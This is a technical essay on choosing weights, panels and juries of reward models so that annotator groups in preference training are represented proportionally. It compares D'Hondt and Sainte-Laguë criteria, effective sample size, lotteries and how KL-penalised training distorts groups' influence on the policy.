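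The two results differ by only 1.6 percentage points, and other decisions matter more. The Sainte-Laguë result depends on how much each attribute counts. If the developer counts errors in age twice, the share of the old rises from 0.609 to 0.641, which is above the D'Hondt figure instead of below it. The D'Hondt result depends only on the largest ratio, whichever attribute it comes from, so the developer does not have to choose how much each attribute counts. I think this is only a small advantage, because treating a ratio of 1.25 as equally bad on age and on residence is also a judgement about how much each attribute counts.

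Setting targets for combinations of attributes has a larger effect. If age and residence are unrelated in the population, the targets are 35 per cent each for the old rural and old urban groups, and 15 per cent each for the young rural and young urban groups. The old rural group has no annotators, which works like a cap of zero, so the two criteria agree again. Both scale up the other three groups by the same factor, giving the old urban group 53.8 per cent and each young group 23.1 per cent. Rural people then have 23.1 per cent of the weight against a target of 50, and old people have 53.8 against 70. Both get less weight than under either solution in the table.

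However, both solutions in the table give young urban annotators no weight, because they belong to neither of the groups that are short of their targets. The targets apply only to the totals for each attribute, so both criteria allow this.

The number of combinations also grows quickly as attributes are added. Seven attributes with just three categories each make 2,187 combinations, and the pool of Sana and colleagues had 1,394 raters, so at least 793 combinations would be empty. No weight can fix an empty group, as Hadfield and Konya (2026) stress in *The Global Representativeness Index*, so the remedy is to recruit the missing people.

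Counting people is not enough to set target shares when they can belong to several groups within one attribute, for instance because a form lets them tick two religions. Brill and colleagues study elections in which voters may support several parties, and they treat the calculation of each party's share separately from the rounding to seats. In one of their examples, four of the six voters support the most popular of four parties. Assigning every voter to the most popular party they support gives that party 67 per cent. Letting voters take turns to decide, and averaging over every possible order, gives it 51 per cent. Adding up the shares of the parties each voter supports, and maximising the product of these totals across voters, gives it 53 per cent. All three methods return plain proportions when nobody supports more than one party, but a developer who allows multiple answers has to choose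 a method before applying either criterion.

### What unequal weights cost

Weighting corrects who counts, but it can't add information. In the pool of 1,000 annotators, C's 50 members carry 12 per cent of the weight, so one careless person among them does more damage than one among A's 800. The usual measure of this cost is the effective sample size, which comes from the statistician Leslie Kish. *weightflow* (2026), a paper about survey-weighting software, gives it in a form equivalent to

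$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j w_j\right)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2},$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of annotator $j$. The formula follows from the variance of a weighted average, on the assumption that annotators' judgements are independent and equally noisy.

When everyone in a group has the same weight, the formula depends only on shares. In a pool of $n$ annotators, $n p_i$ belong to group $i$ and each has weight $s_i/p_i$. The weights add up to $n$, and their squares to $n \sum_i s_i^2/p_i$, so

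$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{\sum_i s_i^2/p_i}.$$

For the pool of 1,000, the sum is

$$\frac{0.60^2}{0.80} + \frac{0.28^2}{0.15} + \frac{0.12^2}{0.05} = 0.45 + 0.52 + 0.29 = 1.26,$$

and the effective sample size is 793, or 79 per cent of the annotators. The sum is known as the design effect. Subtracting 1 from it gives $\sum_i (s_i-p_i)^2/p_i$, which is the Sainte-Laguë index with pool shares in place of target shares. The D'Hondt quantity also has a counterpart, because the largest value of $s_i/p_i$ is the largest weight of any individual annotator. Both are smallest when $s = p$, in other words when nobody sets any weights. Representation pulls the shares towards the targets and precision pulls them back towards the pool.

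Hadfield and Konya note that correcting the weights reduces the effective sample size more when a group is under-represented than when it is over-represented by the same amount. If a group is due 10 per cent of the pool but makes up only 5 per cent, the reduction is 5 per cent. If it makes up 15 per cent, the reduction is 2 per cent.

Weighting reduces the effective sample size of real surveys more than in the example, sometimes much more. In *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement of AI* (2026), 5,410 respondents from a US panel have an effective sample size of 3,993 after weighting, or 74 per cent. Hadfield and Konya examined seven rounds of Global Dialogues, an online survey about AI that covers 50 to 70 countries with about 1,075 people per round. Weighting by country, gender and age had an average design effect of 3.04, which by itself would reduce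 the effective sample size to about 350. Their published average of 189 is lower because it also leaves out respondents in groups they couldn't match to population figures. Weighting by country and by urban or rural residence had a design effect of 11.4 because online surveys reach so few rural people. A developer who recruits annotators online to represent a worldwide population can expect similar losses.

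Kish's formula also assumes that annotators err independently. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers raters whose shared working conditions make their judgements similar. With clusters of $m$ raters and a correlation of $\rho$ within each cluster, the effective sample size shrinks by a further factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. In clusters of 200, a correlation of 0.01 would reduce an effective sample of 1,000 judgements to about 334. Nobody has directly measured this correlation among annotators in preference training, so an effective sample size calculated from weights alone is probably too high.

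Weighting can still be better than leaving the pool unweighted, because it corrects the groups' shares, even though it makes the estimate less precise. Suppose 40 per cent of A's members prefer a certain response, and 60 per cent of B's and C's do. Then 48 per cent of the target population prefer it, but only 44 per cent of the pool do. With 1,000 annotators, weighting removes this error of 4 percentage points and raises the random error from about 1.5 points to 1.7. The two effects balance only in a pool of about 40 annotators.

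### Choosing between weightings that meet every target

When attributes overlap, many different weightings often meet all the targets, and all of them are perfect by both criteria. For example, the targets for age and residence could stay the same while the pool has 10 per cent old rural annotators, 30 per cent old urban, 20 per cent young rural and 40 per cent young urban. Any share between 20 and 50 per cent for the old rural annotators would then meet the targets, if the other three shares adjust.

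Survey statisticians usually decide by keeping the weights close to equal. Barratt, Angeris and Boyd (2020), in *Optimal Representative Sample Weighting*, treat this as an optimisation problem in which the user chooses how to measure closeness. Raking, which they describe as standard among public pollsters, repeatedly adjusts the weights to fit one attribute at a time until all of them fit. This minimises the relative entropy between the weights and equal weights. Linear weighting minimises the chi-squared measure instead, which maximises the effective sample size. A developer could instead use the D'Hondt form and minimise the largest individual weight.

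| Method | Share of old rural annotators | Largest individual weight | Weight of each young urban annotator | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raking | 32.9% | 3.29 | 0.32 | 58% |
| Linear weighting (Sainte-Laguë form) | 25.6% | 2.56 | 0.14 | 62% |
| Smallest largest weight (D'Hondt form) | 20.0% | 2.00 | 0 | 59% |

All three weightings represent people perfectly under both criteria, but the two criteria favour different ways of weighting the pool. The D'Hondt form limits each annotator to twice the average weight, but it discards the judgements of the young urban annotators, who are 40 per cent of the pool. Linear weighting gives them a seventh of the average weight. Raking never reduces anyone's weight to zero, which may justify a slightly smaller effective sample.

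### Clipping

Many developers would rather miss the targets slightly than give a few people large weights. Sana and colleagues mention clipping (capping the weights) as a way to control variance when a few raters hold most of the weight. Barratt and colleagues give the example of keeping every weight between half and twice the average.

When each annotator belongs to one group, a limit of $c$ on individual weights is a cap of $c p_i$ on group $i$. The result for caps then applies, and both criteria clip in the same way, with $s_i = \min(c p_i, t v_i)$. For the pool of 1,000:

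| Limit on weights | A | B | C | Largest ratio | Sainte-Laguë index | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0% | 28.0% | 12.0% | 1.00 | 0 | 79% |
| 2 | 61.4% | 28.6% | 10.0% | 1.02 | 0.004 | 82% |
| 1.5 | 70.0% | 22.5% | 7.5% | 1.17 | 0.044 | 94% |
| 1 | 80.0% | 15.0% | 5.0% | 1.33 | 0.168 | 100% |

Programmers often clip the weights and then rescale them so that the average is 1 again. With a limit of 2, rescaling raises the weight of C's annotators to 2.04. The rescaled weights are still the best possible, but for a limit of 2.04 instead of 2.

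A smoother compromise is to minimise the two squared indices together, one measured from the targets and the other from the pool:

$$\sum_i \frac{(s_i-v_i)^2}{v_i} + k \sum_i \frac{(s_i-p_i)^2}{p_i}.$$

The solution gives each group a share proportional to $1/(1/v_i + k/p_i)$, which is a kind of average of its target and pool shares. When $k$ is about 0.67, the effective sample size is 94 per cent, the same as with clipping at a limit of 1.5. The Sainte-Laguë index is then 0.043, compared with 0.044 for clipping. Clipping is therefore nearly as good as the best compromise even by the squared measure, and it is much easier to explain.

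Clipping takes weight from the people the weighting was meant to help, since the most under-recruited groups have the largest weights. At a limit of 1.5, C has 62.5 per cent of its proportional share of the weight, and what B and C lose goes to A, which already had too many annotators. In the example where 48 per cent of the target population prefer a response, this moves the estimate by 2 points. With 1,000 annotators, clipping raises the typical error, counting both bias and noise, from 1.7 to 2.6 points. With 100 annotators, it lowers the error from 5.5 to 5.4 points, which is too small a gain to justify clipping.

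## Where training still needs whole people and whole models

Loss weights can be fractional, but they only multiply judgements that somebody has supplied, and a developer can't recruit a fraction of a person. A panel that judges every prompt has a fixed number of members, and a jury of reward models usually gives each model one vote. A batch, the small set of comparisons that training processes before each update to the model, also has a whole number of places. In each case the developer has to round, and so has to choose again between D'Hondt and Sainte-Laguë. The choice matters less as the numbers grow, and a developer who can repeat the draw may be able to avoid it.

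### How far a larger panel helps

With target shares of 60, 28 and 12 per cent, the two methods disagreed on a panel of five. On a panel of 145, the groups' exact entitlements are 87, 40.6 and 17.4 seats, and both methods award 87, 41 and 17. No group exceeds its entitlement by more than 1 per cent, and the Sainte-Laguë index is about 0.0001.

This agreement is partly luck. Adding 25 seats raises the three dues by exactly 15, 7 and 3, and both methods award the extra seats in those numbers. Each method therefore gives every group the same surplus or shortfall on panels of 30, 55, 80, 105 and 130 as on a panel of five.

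| Seats | D'Hondt | Ratio of the 12% group | Sainte-Laguë | Ratio of the 12% group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4–1–0 | 0 | 3–1–1 | 1.67 |
| 30 | 19–8–3 | 0.83 | 18–8–4 | 1.11 |
| 130 | 79–36–15 | 0.96 | 78–36–16 | 1.03 |
| 145 | 87–41–17 | 0.98 | 87–41–17 | 0.98 |

In every run of 25 consecutive panel sizes, the methods agree on eleven and disagree on six, and one of them produces a tie on the other eight. Disagreements are no rarer on larger panels, but they affect a smaller proportion of the seats. With these shares, each disagreement is over a single seat, which is a fifth of a panel of five and less than 1 per cent of a panel of 130.

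D'Hondt's advantage for large groups also shrinks as a share of the panel as the panel grows. By Janson's formula, a group with 70 per cent of the target among five groups gains 1.25 seats on average, whatever the size of the panel. That is 12.5 per cent of a panel of ten but under 1 per cent of a panel of 145.

The choice of rule can still determine whether a very small group gets a seat. If ten groups share 145 seats and one of them has half a per cent of the target, Pukelsheim's formulas imply that this group is certain to get a seat under Sainte-Laguë but can't get one under D'Hondt.

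If a developer fills every batch of 64 places by rule, D'Hondt gives the three groups 39, 18 and 7 places, and Sainte-Laguë gives them 38, 18 and 8. The smallest group then supplies 10.9 per cent of every batch under D'Hondt, or 12.5 per cent under Sainte-Laguë, instead of 12 per cent. Because every batch is rounded the same way, the error never cancels out over the thousands of batches used in training.

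The remedy is to treat the whole training run as one long panel. A divisor method awards places one at a time and never takes one back, so it can fill the batches in order. After 1,000 batches of 64 places, either method will have given the three groups exactly 38,400, 17,920 and 7,680 places. Gölz, Peters and Procaccia (2022) point out in *In This Apportionment Lottery, the House Always Wins* that factories solve a similar problem when one production line has to alternate between products in fixed proportions.

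### Drawing lots for the last seat

A lottery can also account for fractions of a seat. Gölz and colleagues describe a simple procedure that Grimmett proposed in 2004. It places the groups in random order along a line and gives each a stretch as long as the exact number of seats it is due. It then marks the line at one-unit intervals from a random starting point, and each group gets a seat for every mark on its stretch. A group due 1.4 seats always gets one and has a 40 per cent chance of a second. Every group therefore gets its due rounded up or down, and exactly its due on average.

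On the panel of five, the three groups are due 3, 1.4 and 0.6 seats. The lottery gives a 3–1–1 split with a probability of 60 per cent and a 3–2–0 split with a probability of 40 per cent. It never gives D'Hondt's 4–1–0, because the largest group is due exactly three seats.

The average allocation is perfect by both criteria, but the individual panels are not. Their Sainte-Laguë index averages 0.114, against 0.076 for the panel that Sainte-Laguë's method always picks. Their largest ratio averages 1.57, against 1.33 for D'Hondt's panel. A developer who draws one panel and keeps it for a year gets a worse panel on average, with no further draws to balance it. A group that drew no seat doesn't benefit from having had a 60 per cent chance of one.

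Lotteries make more sense for a developer who replaces the panel often. A group due 1.5 seats might get only one every time under a fixed rule, but a lottery would give it an average of 1.5 over the long run. Independent draws can still leave long gaps between a group's seats. Over five panels of five, the smallest group is due three seats in total, but independent draws give it exactly three only 35 per cent of the time. Gölz and colleagues devised cumulative rounding, which links the draws so that each group's total after every panel equals the number of seats it is due so far, rounded up or down. The smallest group would then have exactly three seats after five panels.

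The same technique helps if the budget grows after recruitment. It produces a lottery in which adding a seat to the panel never takes one away from any group, so the developer never has to dismiss one person to hire another.

Lotteries are also less sensitive to errors in the targets. After the 2020 census New York lost its 27th seat in the House of Representatives, which it would have kept with 89 more residents. Gölz and colleagues calculate that under a lottery those 89 people would have changed the state's expected number of seats by 0.0001. Developers take some of their targets from surveys with much larger errors than a census, so they have good reason to consider a lottery.

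### A lottery over whole panels

Drawing lots between groups is not enough when a panel has to match the population on age, religion and education at once, because each person belongs to a group on all three. Organisers of citizens' assemblies, panels of randomly chosen residents who deliberate on public policy, have faced this problem for years. They invite thousands of people and select the panel from those who volunteer, using quotas such as 19 to 21 women on a panel of 40. Graduates, for example, volunteer more readily than other people, so organisers have to give volunteers unequal chances of selection to meet the quotas.

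Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, developed LEXIMIN, an algorithm that keeps people's chances of selection as equal as the quotas allow. It makes the lowest chance as high as possible, then the second-lowest, and so on. This is Adams's criterion with tie-breaks, applied to people's chances instead of groups' seats.

There are too many possible panels to list, so the algorithm starts with a few that meet the quotas and finds the fairest probabilities for drawing each one. It then adds the panel that would improve fairness most and repeats the calculation, stopping when no other panel would help. It draws one panel using the final probabilities.

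In one real assembly, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 places, so an equal chance for each would have been 6.4 per cent. The older algorithm gave at least one volunteer a chance of 0.03 per cent or less, while LEXIMIN gave everyone at least 2.6 per cent.

Sana and colleagues applied LEXIMIN to the 1,394 raters in their PRISM pool to select a panel of 145 that matched US adults on seven attributes. They allowed each category to miss its target by up to 10 per cent of that target. According to their calculations, no larger panel could meet these limits.

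The limits allow more variation than either apportionment rule would. A category with a 12 per cent target may have 16 to 19 seats, whereas both rules would give it 17 in the three-group example. On the panel Sana and colleagues drew, the largest deviation was 4.4 percentage points, or about six seats. A category due 1 per cent of the panel would need between 1.3 and 1.6 people, a range that contains no whole number. Quotas of this kind would therefore need a rounding rule for rare categories, and they set no quotas for "Other" and "Prefer not to say".

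### Why selection probabilities can serve as weights

If $\pi_i$ is the probability that the lottery selects person $i$, the probabilities add up to the panel size, $k$. Adding them up within a group gives the group's expected number of seats. Let $L_i(\theta)$ be the mean loss on person $i$'s comparisons for a model with parameters $\theta$. The loss on a panel $S$, written $L_S(\theta)$, is the average of $L_i(\theta)$ over its members, and person $i$ contributes to it with probability $\pi_i$. On average over the lottery, the panel's loss is therefore

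$$\mathbb{E}[L_S(\theta)] = \sum_i \frac{\pi_i}{k}\, L_i(\theta).$$

The right-hand side is a weighted loss over the whole pool. A developer can therefore keep everybody's judgements, weight each person by their chance of selection, and get the loss that panels from this lottery would have on average. The weights can be any fraction, even though each panel consists of whole people.

### What happened when Sana and colleagues trained on both

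Sana and colleagues compared five versions of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. One had no further training. They trained the others by direct preference optimisation on all the raters without weights, on all the raters weighted by selection probability, on the drawn panel, and on the 230 raters whom PRISM labels as representative of the United States. (A later version of the study, *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, keeps the panel and the weighting scheme.)

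The test of the five models used 75 principles for chatbots that about 1,000 US adults had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers to each question five times, with the answers in a different random order each time. This produced 15,000 rankings.

The model trained on the panel beat the model trained on all raters in 61.8 per cent of comparisons. The weighted version beat the all-rater model in only 52.0 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 50.6 to 53.4). The next table shows how many of the other four models each model outranked on average. All four trained models received 3,538 updates of about 33 comparisons each, so training repeated the smaller datasets many more times.

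| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Passes through the data | Rivals outranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn panel | 145 | 5,737 | about 20 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's US subset | 230 | 9,541 | about 12 | 2.12 |
| All raters, weighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
| All raters, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| None | – | – | 0 | 1.49 |

The panel did much better even though the weighted loss equals the average panel's loss. This is possible because the equation holds for fixed parameters, and training changes the parameters to suit the data. A model trained on one panel can learn the particular habits of those 145 people. The equation also concerns the average over many panels, and Sana and colleagues drew only one. Their confidence intervals come from resampling the judge's rankings, so they don't show how much the result would vary with another panel or another training run.

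Repetition is a more serious problem. Models trained for more passes through the data ranked higher, and the two trained for two passes each were close together. The starting model had no training as a chat assistant, so training on the same good answers 20 times may have made the panel's model a better assistant in general, whoever was on the panel. The model trained on PRISM's US subset also beat both versions that used all the raters, although it involved no lottery.

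The two models trained on the smaller datasets changed more than the two trained on all the raters. The panel's model moved about 15 per cent further from the starting point than the unweighted model, so Sana and colleagues retrained the panel's model with 2,200 updates, which made the two changes similar in size. It still came first, and its lead over the unweighted model fell only from 0.53 to 0.50 rivals. Larger changes are therefore unlikely to explain the result, but 2,200 updates still mean about 12 passes through the panel's data. None of the five models was trained on 145 people drawn at random from the pool without quotas, a comparison that would show how much the repetition contributed.

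Sana and colleagues suggest that the panel beat PRISM's US subset because LEXIMIN protects people in rare categories and gives equal chances to people with the same attributes. But these are properties of the lottery, and a single drawn panel may not benefit from them. The weighted model used the same probabilities on all the data, so it should have benefited at least as much.

The weighted model's small lead is also hard to interpret, because its training corrected for both how many comparisons each person supplied and who was in the pool, while the unweighted model's training corrected for neither. Either correction could account for the difference. Dividing by the total weight in each batch also weakens the weights slightly. In a batch with one comparison, the weight would cancel out completely. In a batch of 33, a person with three times the average weight has roughly 2.8 times the average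 effect.

The judge, GPT-5.2, was fairly consistent from one ranking to the next, but it may not rank answers as the US public would. It preferred the longer of two answers 53.7 per cent of the time, which is further from an even split than the weighted model's result of 52.0 per cent. Small differences in length between the models' answers could therefore affect that result, but could hardly affect the panel's 61.8 per cent.

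The five models finished in the same order when Sana and colleagues repeated the experiment using Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. They report that the advantage of their methods grew with model size. The weighted model's lead over the unweighted one did grow, from 0.04 to 0.08 rivals, but the panel's lead over the unweighted model showed no clear trend, at 0.49, 0.56 and 0.53.

The best-supported conclusion is that correcting the weights did no harm and may have helped slightly. The experiment provides no evidence for D'Hondt or Sainte-Laguë, because the panel's composition came from quotas with wide limits and the weights from the lottery.

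### Juries of reward models

Models can stand in for people on a panel. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) proposes a jury of reward models, each fitted to one person. Each model ranks the candidate answers, and a voting rule picks the one that the user sees. The models share a few basic scoring functions, so adding a juror only requires fitting a weight for each function. Freedman's demonstration uses six functions, for care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. A developer can add people as values change, without retraining the language model.

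Freedman tested the idea on simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, with invented but plausible moral outlooks. Each jury had 30 members. On a question about gender equality, the juries from the three centuries chose three different answers. A mixed jury with ten members from each century usually chose the 16th-century answer under two voting rules (plurality and instant runoff) and the 20th-century answer under two others (Borda and Copeland).

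Freedman drew equal numbers of jurors from each century and left better ways of choosing them to future work. An apportionment rule could set the number from each group when the groups deserve unequal shares. The choice of rule can change the result. For a jury of 30 with targets of 60, 28 and 12 per cent, D'Hondt gives 19, 8 and 3 jurors, while Sainte-Laguë gives 18, 8 and 4.

Moving one of a jury's 30 seats to another group probably matters less than which individuals fill the seats. Freedman drew each jury 200 times. Every draw of the mixed jury had ten jurors from each century, but on a question about marriage, its most frequent winner under instant runoff won only 41 per cent of the draws.

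Jurors are also easier to count in fractions than people are, because all four voting rules that Freedman tried can count a ballot as a fraction of a vote. On the 18–8–4 jury, giving the three groups' jurors 1, 1.05 and 0.9 votes each would match the targets exactly. The developer has to round only if they insist on one vote per juror, perhaps because that is easier to explain to the public.

A developer can make the jury larger by keeping jurors for longer, but their views may go out of date. Freedman shows that if the population's values shift by at most $\delta$ between rounds of recruitment and each juror serves for $\omega$ rounds, these shifts add at most $(\omega-1)\delta/2$ to the distance between the jury's values and the current population's.

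### How many models a jury needs

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) sets a different standard for a collection of reward models. For every pair of responses, the fraction of models that score the first higher should match the fraction of annotators who prefer it. The method allows fractional weights on the models and needs no information about which group anyone belongs to. The paper measures error as the squared gap between the two fractions, averaged over pairs.

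They prove that the number of models needed for an average error of $\varepsilon$ grows only in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, however many annotators there are. Random sampling shows why. If a fraction $p$ of annotators prefer a response, and the jury consists of perfect copies of $k$ annotators drawn at random, the expected squared error is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{k} \le \frac{1}{4k}.$$

A jury of 100 would typically be off by 5 percentage points or less, and a jury of 30 by 9 points or less. The one-seat difference between D'Hondt and Sainte-Laguë is minor compared with those errors.

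No reward model can copy an annotator perfectly, so Halpern and colleagues train the models one after another, each on the errors the earlier ones left. In their tests, the resulting collections matched annotators' disagreements better than the best possible single reward model could.

A developer can provably remove models with extreme views while losing only a limited amount of accuracy. That is reassuring if those models are faulty, but removing them could also silence a minority. Suppose that 12 per cent of annotators disagree with everybody else on every comparison. A model that represents them disagrees with a randomly chosen annotator 88 per cent of the time, and a model of the majority does so 12 per cent of the time. A developer who removes every model with more than seven times the lowest rate of disagreement would remove all the minority's models, and the average squared error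 would rise only to $0.12^2$, or about 0.014.

Even a jury with perfect shares can ignore a minority if it decides every question by majority vote. Peters describes an experiment on moral choices for self-driving cars, in which a model of each participant voted on a series of decisions. Under a Borda-style rule the decisions followed the majority, while under proportional rules they reflected several perspectives. A developer could instead pick one model at random for each answer, with probabilities equal to the target shares. Halpern and colleagues list this among the ways to use their collections. Random selection makes the shares exact on average, but it gives different users different answers.

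### Choosing jurors when nobody has defined the groups

D'Hondt and Sainte-Laguë need a list of groups and a target share for each, and a developer may have neither. Phragmén's idea of loads extends both to this case. Each annotator approves any number of candidate jurors. When a candidate wins a seat, the annotators who approved that candidate share one unit of load. The best jury spreads the load most evenly across annotators.

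When the annotators form separate blocs, each approving only its own list, minimising the largest load gives D'Hondt's rule, and minimising the sum of squared loads gives Sainte-Laguë's.

*Phragmén's and Thiele's election methods* illustrates this with two seats and seven voters. Five of the voters approve A and B, and the other two approve C and D.

| Elected | Load on each of the five | Load on each of the two | Largest load | Sum of squared loads |
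|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| A and C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| C and D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

D'Hondt's criterion elects A and B, and the two voters get nobody. Sainte-Laguë's elects one candidate from each list.

Loads become more useful when approvals overlap, because annotators no longer have to belong to one bloc. Brill, Janson and colleagues (2021), in *Phragmén's Voting Methods and Justified Representation*, show that D'Hondt's floor guarantee still holds in a new form. Suppose the rule minimises the largest load and breaks ties by the next-largest. If a set of voters is large enough to be due $\ell$ seats, and they all approve the same $\ell$ candidates, then at least $\ell$ of the winners will each be approved by someone in that set. The guarantee covers every such set, including ones that no questionnaire would have identified.

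Minimising squared loads offers no such guarantee. In an example from Brill and colleagues, 67 of 100 voters approve one list, and three small blocs of 12, 11 and 10 each approve a candidate of their own. The 67 are due just over four of six seats but get three, so two-thirds of the voters don't have a majority on the jury. D'Hondt's method would give them five and leave the two smallest blocs without a juror. The guarantee is still a substantial argument for D'Hondt's side when a jury's groups are undefined.

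Both criteria can favour a very poor result when nearly everyone approves of one candidate. *Phragmén's and Thiele's election methods* gives an example in which 100 voters approve A and B, 100 approve A and C, one approves only B and one approves only C. With two seats, electing B and C gives all 202 voters exactly the same load, so the result is perfect by either criterion even though it leaves out A, whom 200 of them approve.

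Phragmén preferred to fill the seats one at a time, each time choosing the candidate who would keep the largest load on any voter as small as possible. This procedure elects A first and then either B or C. Brill and colleagues prove that it keeps the guarantee for large sets of voters, and it is much faster than searching through every possible jury. When voters form separate blocs, it too gives D'Hondt's result.

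To use it, a developer would need to know which reward models each annotator approves. The developer could count an annotator as approving every model that correctly predicts, say, 80 per cent of that person's choices. With a low threshold, almost every annotator would approve almost every model, and with a high one, many would approve none. No one seems to have tried this on a jury of reward models, so the right threshold is unknown.

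## Why a share of the weight is not a share of the influence

Setting the weights or choosing a panel fixes each group's share of the training signal, but not its influence on the finished policy. Training turns disagreements among annotators into probabilities over responses, and those probabilities rarely match the groups' shares. A group with exactly the weight it is due can have almost total influence over the policy or almost none.

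### One disagreement, worked through

Suppose people with 60 per cent of the weight always prefer response 1, and people with 40 per cent always prefer response 2. These are also the target shares, so the weights score perfectly on both criteria. The fitted reward gap is $\ln(0.6/0.4) = \ln 1.5$, or about 0.41 points.

Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy with the highest expected reward, less a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the starting model. At the best policy, moving a sliver of probability from one response to another brings no gain, so $r(y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$ must be the same for every response. Rearranging this, as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) does in more detail, gives

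$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

If the starting model gives the two responses equal probability, the policy's odds are

$$\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)} = e^{(\ln 1.5)/\beta} = 1.5^{1/\beta}.$$

| $\beta$ | Response 1 | Response 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.0% | 49.0% |
| 1 | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| 0.5 | 69.2% | 30.8% |
| 0.1 | 98.3% | 1.7% |
| 0.04 | 99.996% | 0.004% |

The policy is proportional only at $\beta = 1$. A stronger penalty keeps it near its initial even split, and a weaker one makes it produce the majority's favourite answer nearly every time. At $\beta = 0.1$, the majority's favourite appears at 1.64 times its target share and the minority's at 0.04 times, so the Sainte-Laguë index is 0.61 for the answers, compared with 0 for the weights. Direct preference optimisation leads to the same odds of the majority's favourite over the minority's, because it fits the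 policy so that $\beta$ times the log of those odds equals $\ln 1.5$.

Some developers train with penalties far below 1. *PrAg-PO* (2026), a paper on training models to solve mathematics problems, calls 0.04 "substantially larger" than its usual setting. The comparison with 1 is rough, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Real policies can also be less varied than the formula implies. In toy experiments from *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training at $\beta = 0.02$ removed most of the variety from the policy's outputs, although policies of the same kind could have stayed much closer to the intended mix.

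Kim and colleagues describe the extreme case with no penalty and two nearly tied responses. If slightly more than half of the people prefer response 1, the policy always gives response 1, but it switches entirely to response 2 if a few of them change their minds. With a penalty, the change is gradual but still steep. Near an even split, each percentage point of weight changes the probability of giving a response by about $1/\beta$ percentage points, which is 10 points at $\beta = 0.1$.

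Rounding to whole seats therefore matters most when it gives a group more than half the seats. With targets of 45, 28 and 27 per cent and five seats, D'Hondt's method gives the largest group a majority of the seats even though its target is below half. If the other two groups agree with each other, the largest group's favourite makes up 98 per cent of the answers at $\beta = 0.1$ under D'Hondt's method, compared with 2 per cent under Sainte-Laguë's.

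### Why different weights do not solve the problem

A developer who knows $\beta$ can choose weights that cancel the magnification, but only for one disagreement. At $\beta = 0.1$, for example, weights of 51 and 49 per cent would produce a 60/40 policy. Now suppose that groups A, B and C are due 50, 30 and 20 per cent, and that each disagrees with the other two on some prompts. The table shows what happens at $\beta = 0.5$.

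| Group that stands alone | Target share | Its favourite's share of answers, with weights on target | Weight it would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| B | 30% | 15.5% | 39.6% |
| C | 20% | 5.9% | 33.3% |

The weights in the last column add up to 123 per cent, so no fixed set of weights makes all three results proportional. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) contains a related result for reward models with linear scores. Weighting people's labels can make the fitted model match any weighted average of their preferences, but the weights required can change from one comparison to the next.

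### The starting model's part in the result

So far the starting model has given both responses equal probability. If it instead gives response 2 nine times the probability of response 1, the formula divides the policy's odds of giving response 1 by nine. People who favour response 1 and hold 60 per cent of the weight then get it only 14 per cent of the time at $\beta = 1$, but 87 per cent at $\beta = 0.1$. A $\beta$ of about 0.16 would give them 60 per cent, but a prompt with different starting odds would need a different $\beta$.

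Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that the policy is certain to match the reward model's preferences only if $\beta = 1$ and the starting model gives every response the same probability. No language model does that, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its words and so falls steeply with length. When they drew pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B, the starting model usually gave one response almost all of the probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They add that stopping training early reduces this bias but can't remove it, because the policy is still moving towards the wrong target.

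Xiao and colleagues replace the penalty with a bonus for variety, $-\ln \pi(y)$. The best policy is then proportional to $e^{r(y)}$, which gives 60/40 in the worked case whatever the starting model. But the penalty also keeps the text fluent. Without it, the small model OPT-1.3B produced text with a perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable the words are) of more than 2,300, against about 7 with standard training. They therefore apply the bonus only to responses to which the starting model gives a reasonably high probability. This reduced the mismatch between policy and reward model by 29 per cent for Llama-2-7B and 41 per cent for OPT-1.3B, so more than half of it remained.

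*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the problem to the goal of maximising expected reward, which the penalty only counteracts. It proposes dividing each output's reward by the output's current probability, so that common outputs receive less. The policy's probabilities then become proportional to the original rewards. In the worked case, a 60–40 split would need rewards in that ratio, such as 0.6 and 0.4. Bradley–Terry scores would not work directly, because only the differences between them are meaningful. Scores of 10.4 and 10 describe the same preferences as 0.4 and 0, but would make the policy produce the two outputs almost equally often.

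### More than two responses

With several responses, training without a penalty picks the one with the highest fitted score. This is the winner by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by the average number of rivals that people rank below it. Kim and colleagues give a proof for data in which every pair of responses counts equally. At the minimum of the loss, its slope with respect to each score is zero, so for every response $i$

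$$\sum_{j \ne i} P(y_i \succ y_j) = \sum_{j \ne i} \frac{1}{1+e^{r_j - r_i}}.$$

The left-hand side is the Borda score. The right-hand side is larger for responses with higher fitted scores, so the Borda scores and the fitted scores rank the responses in the same order.

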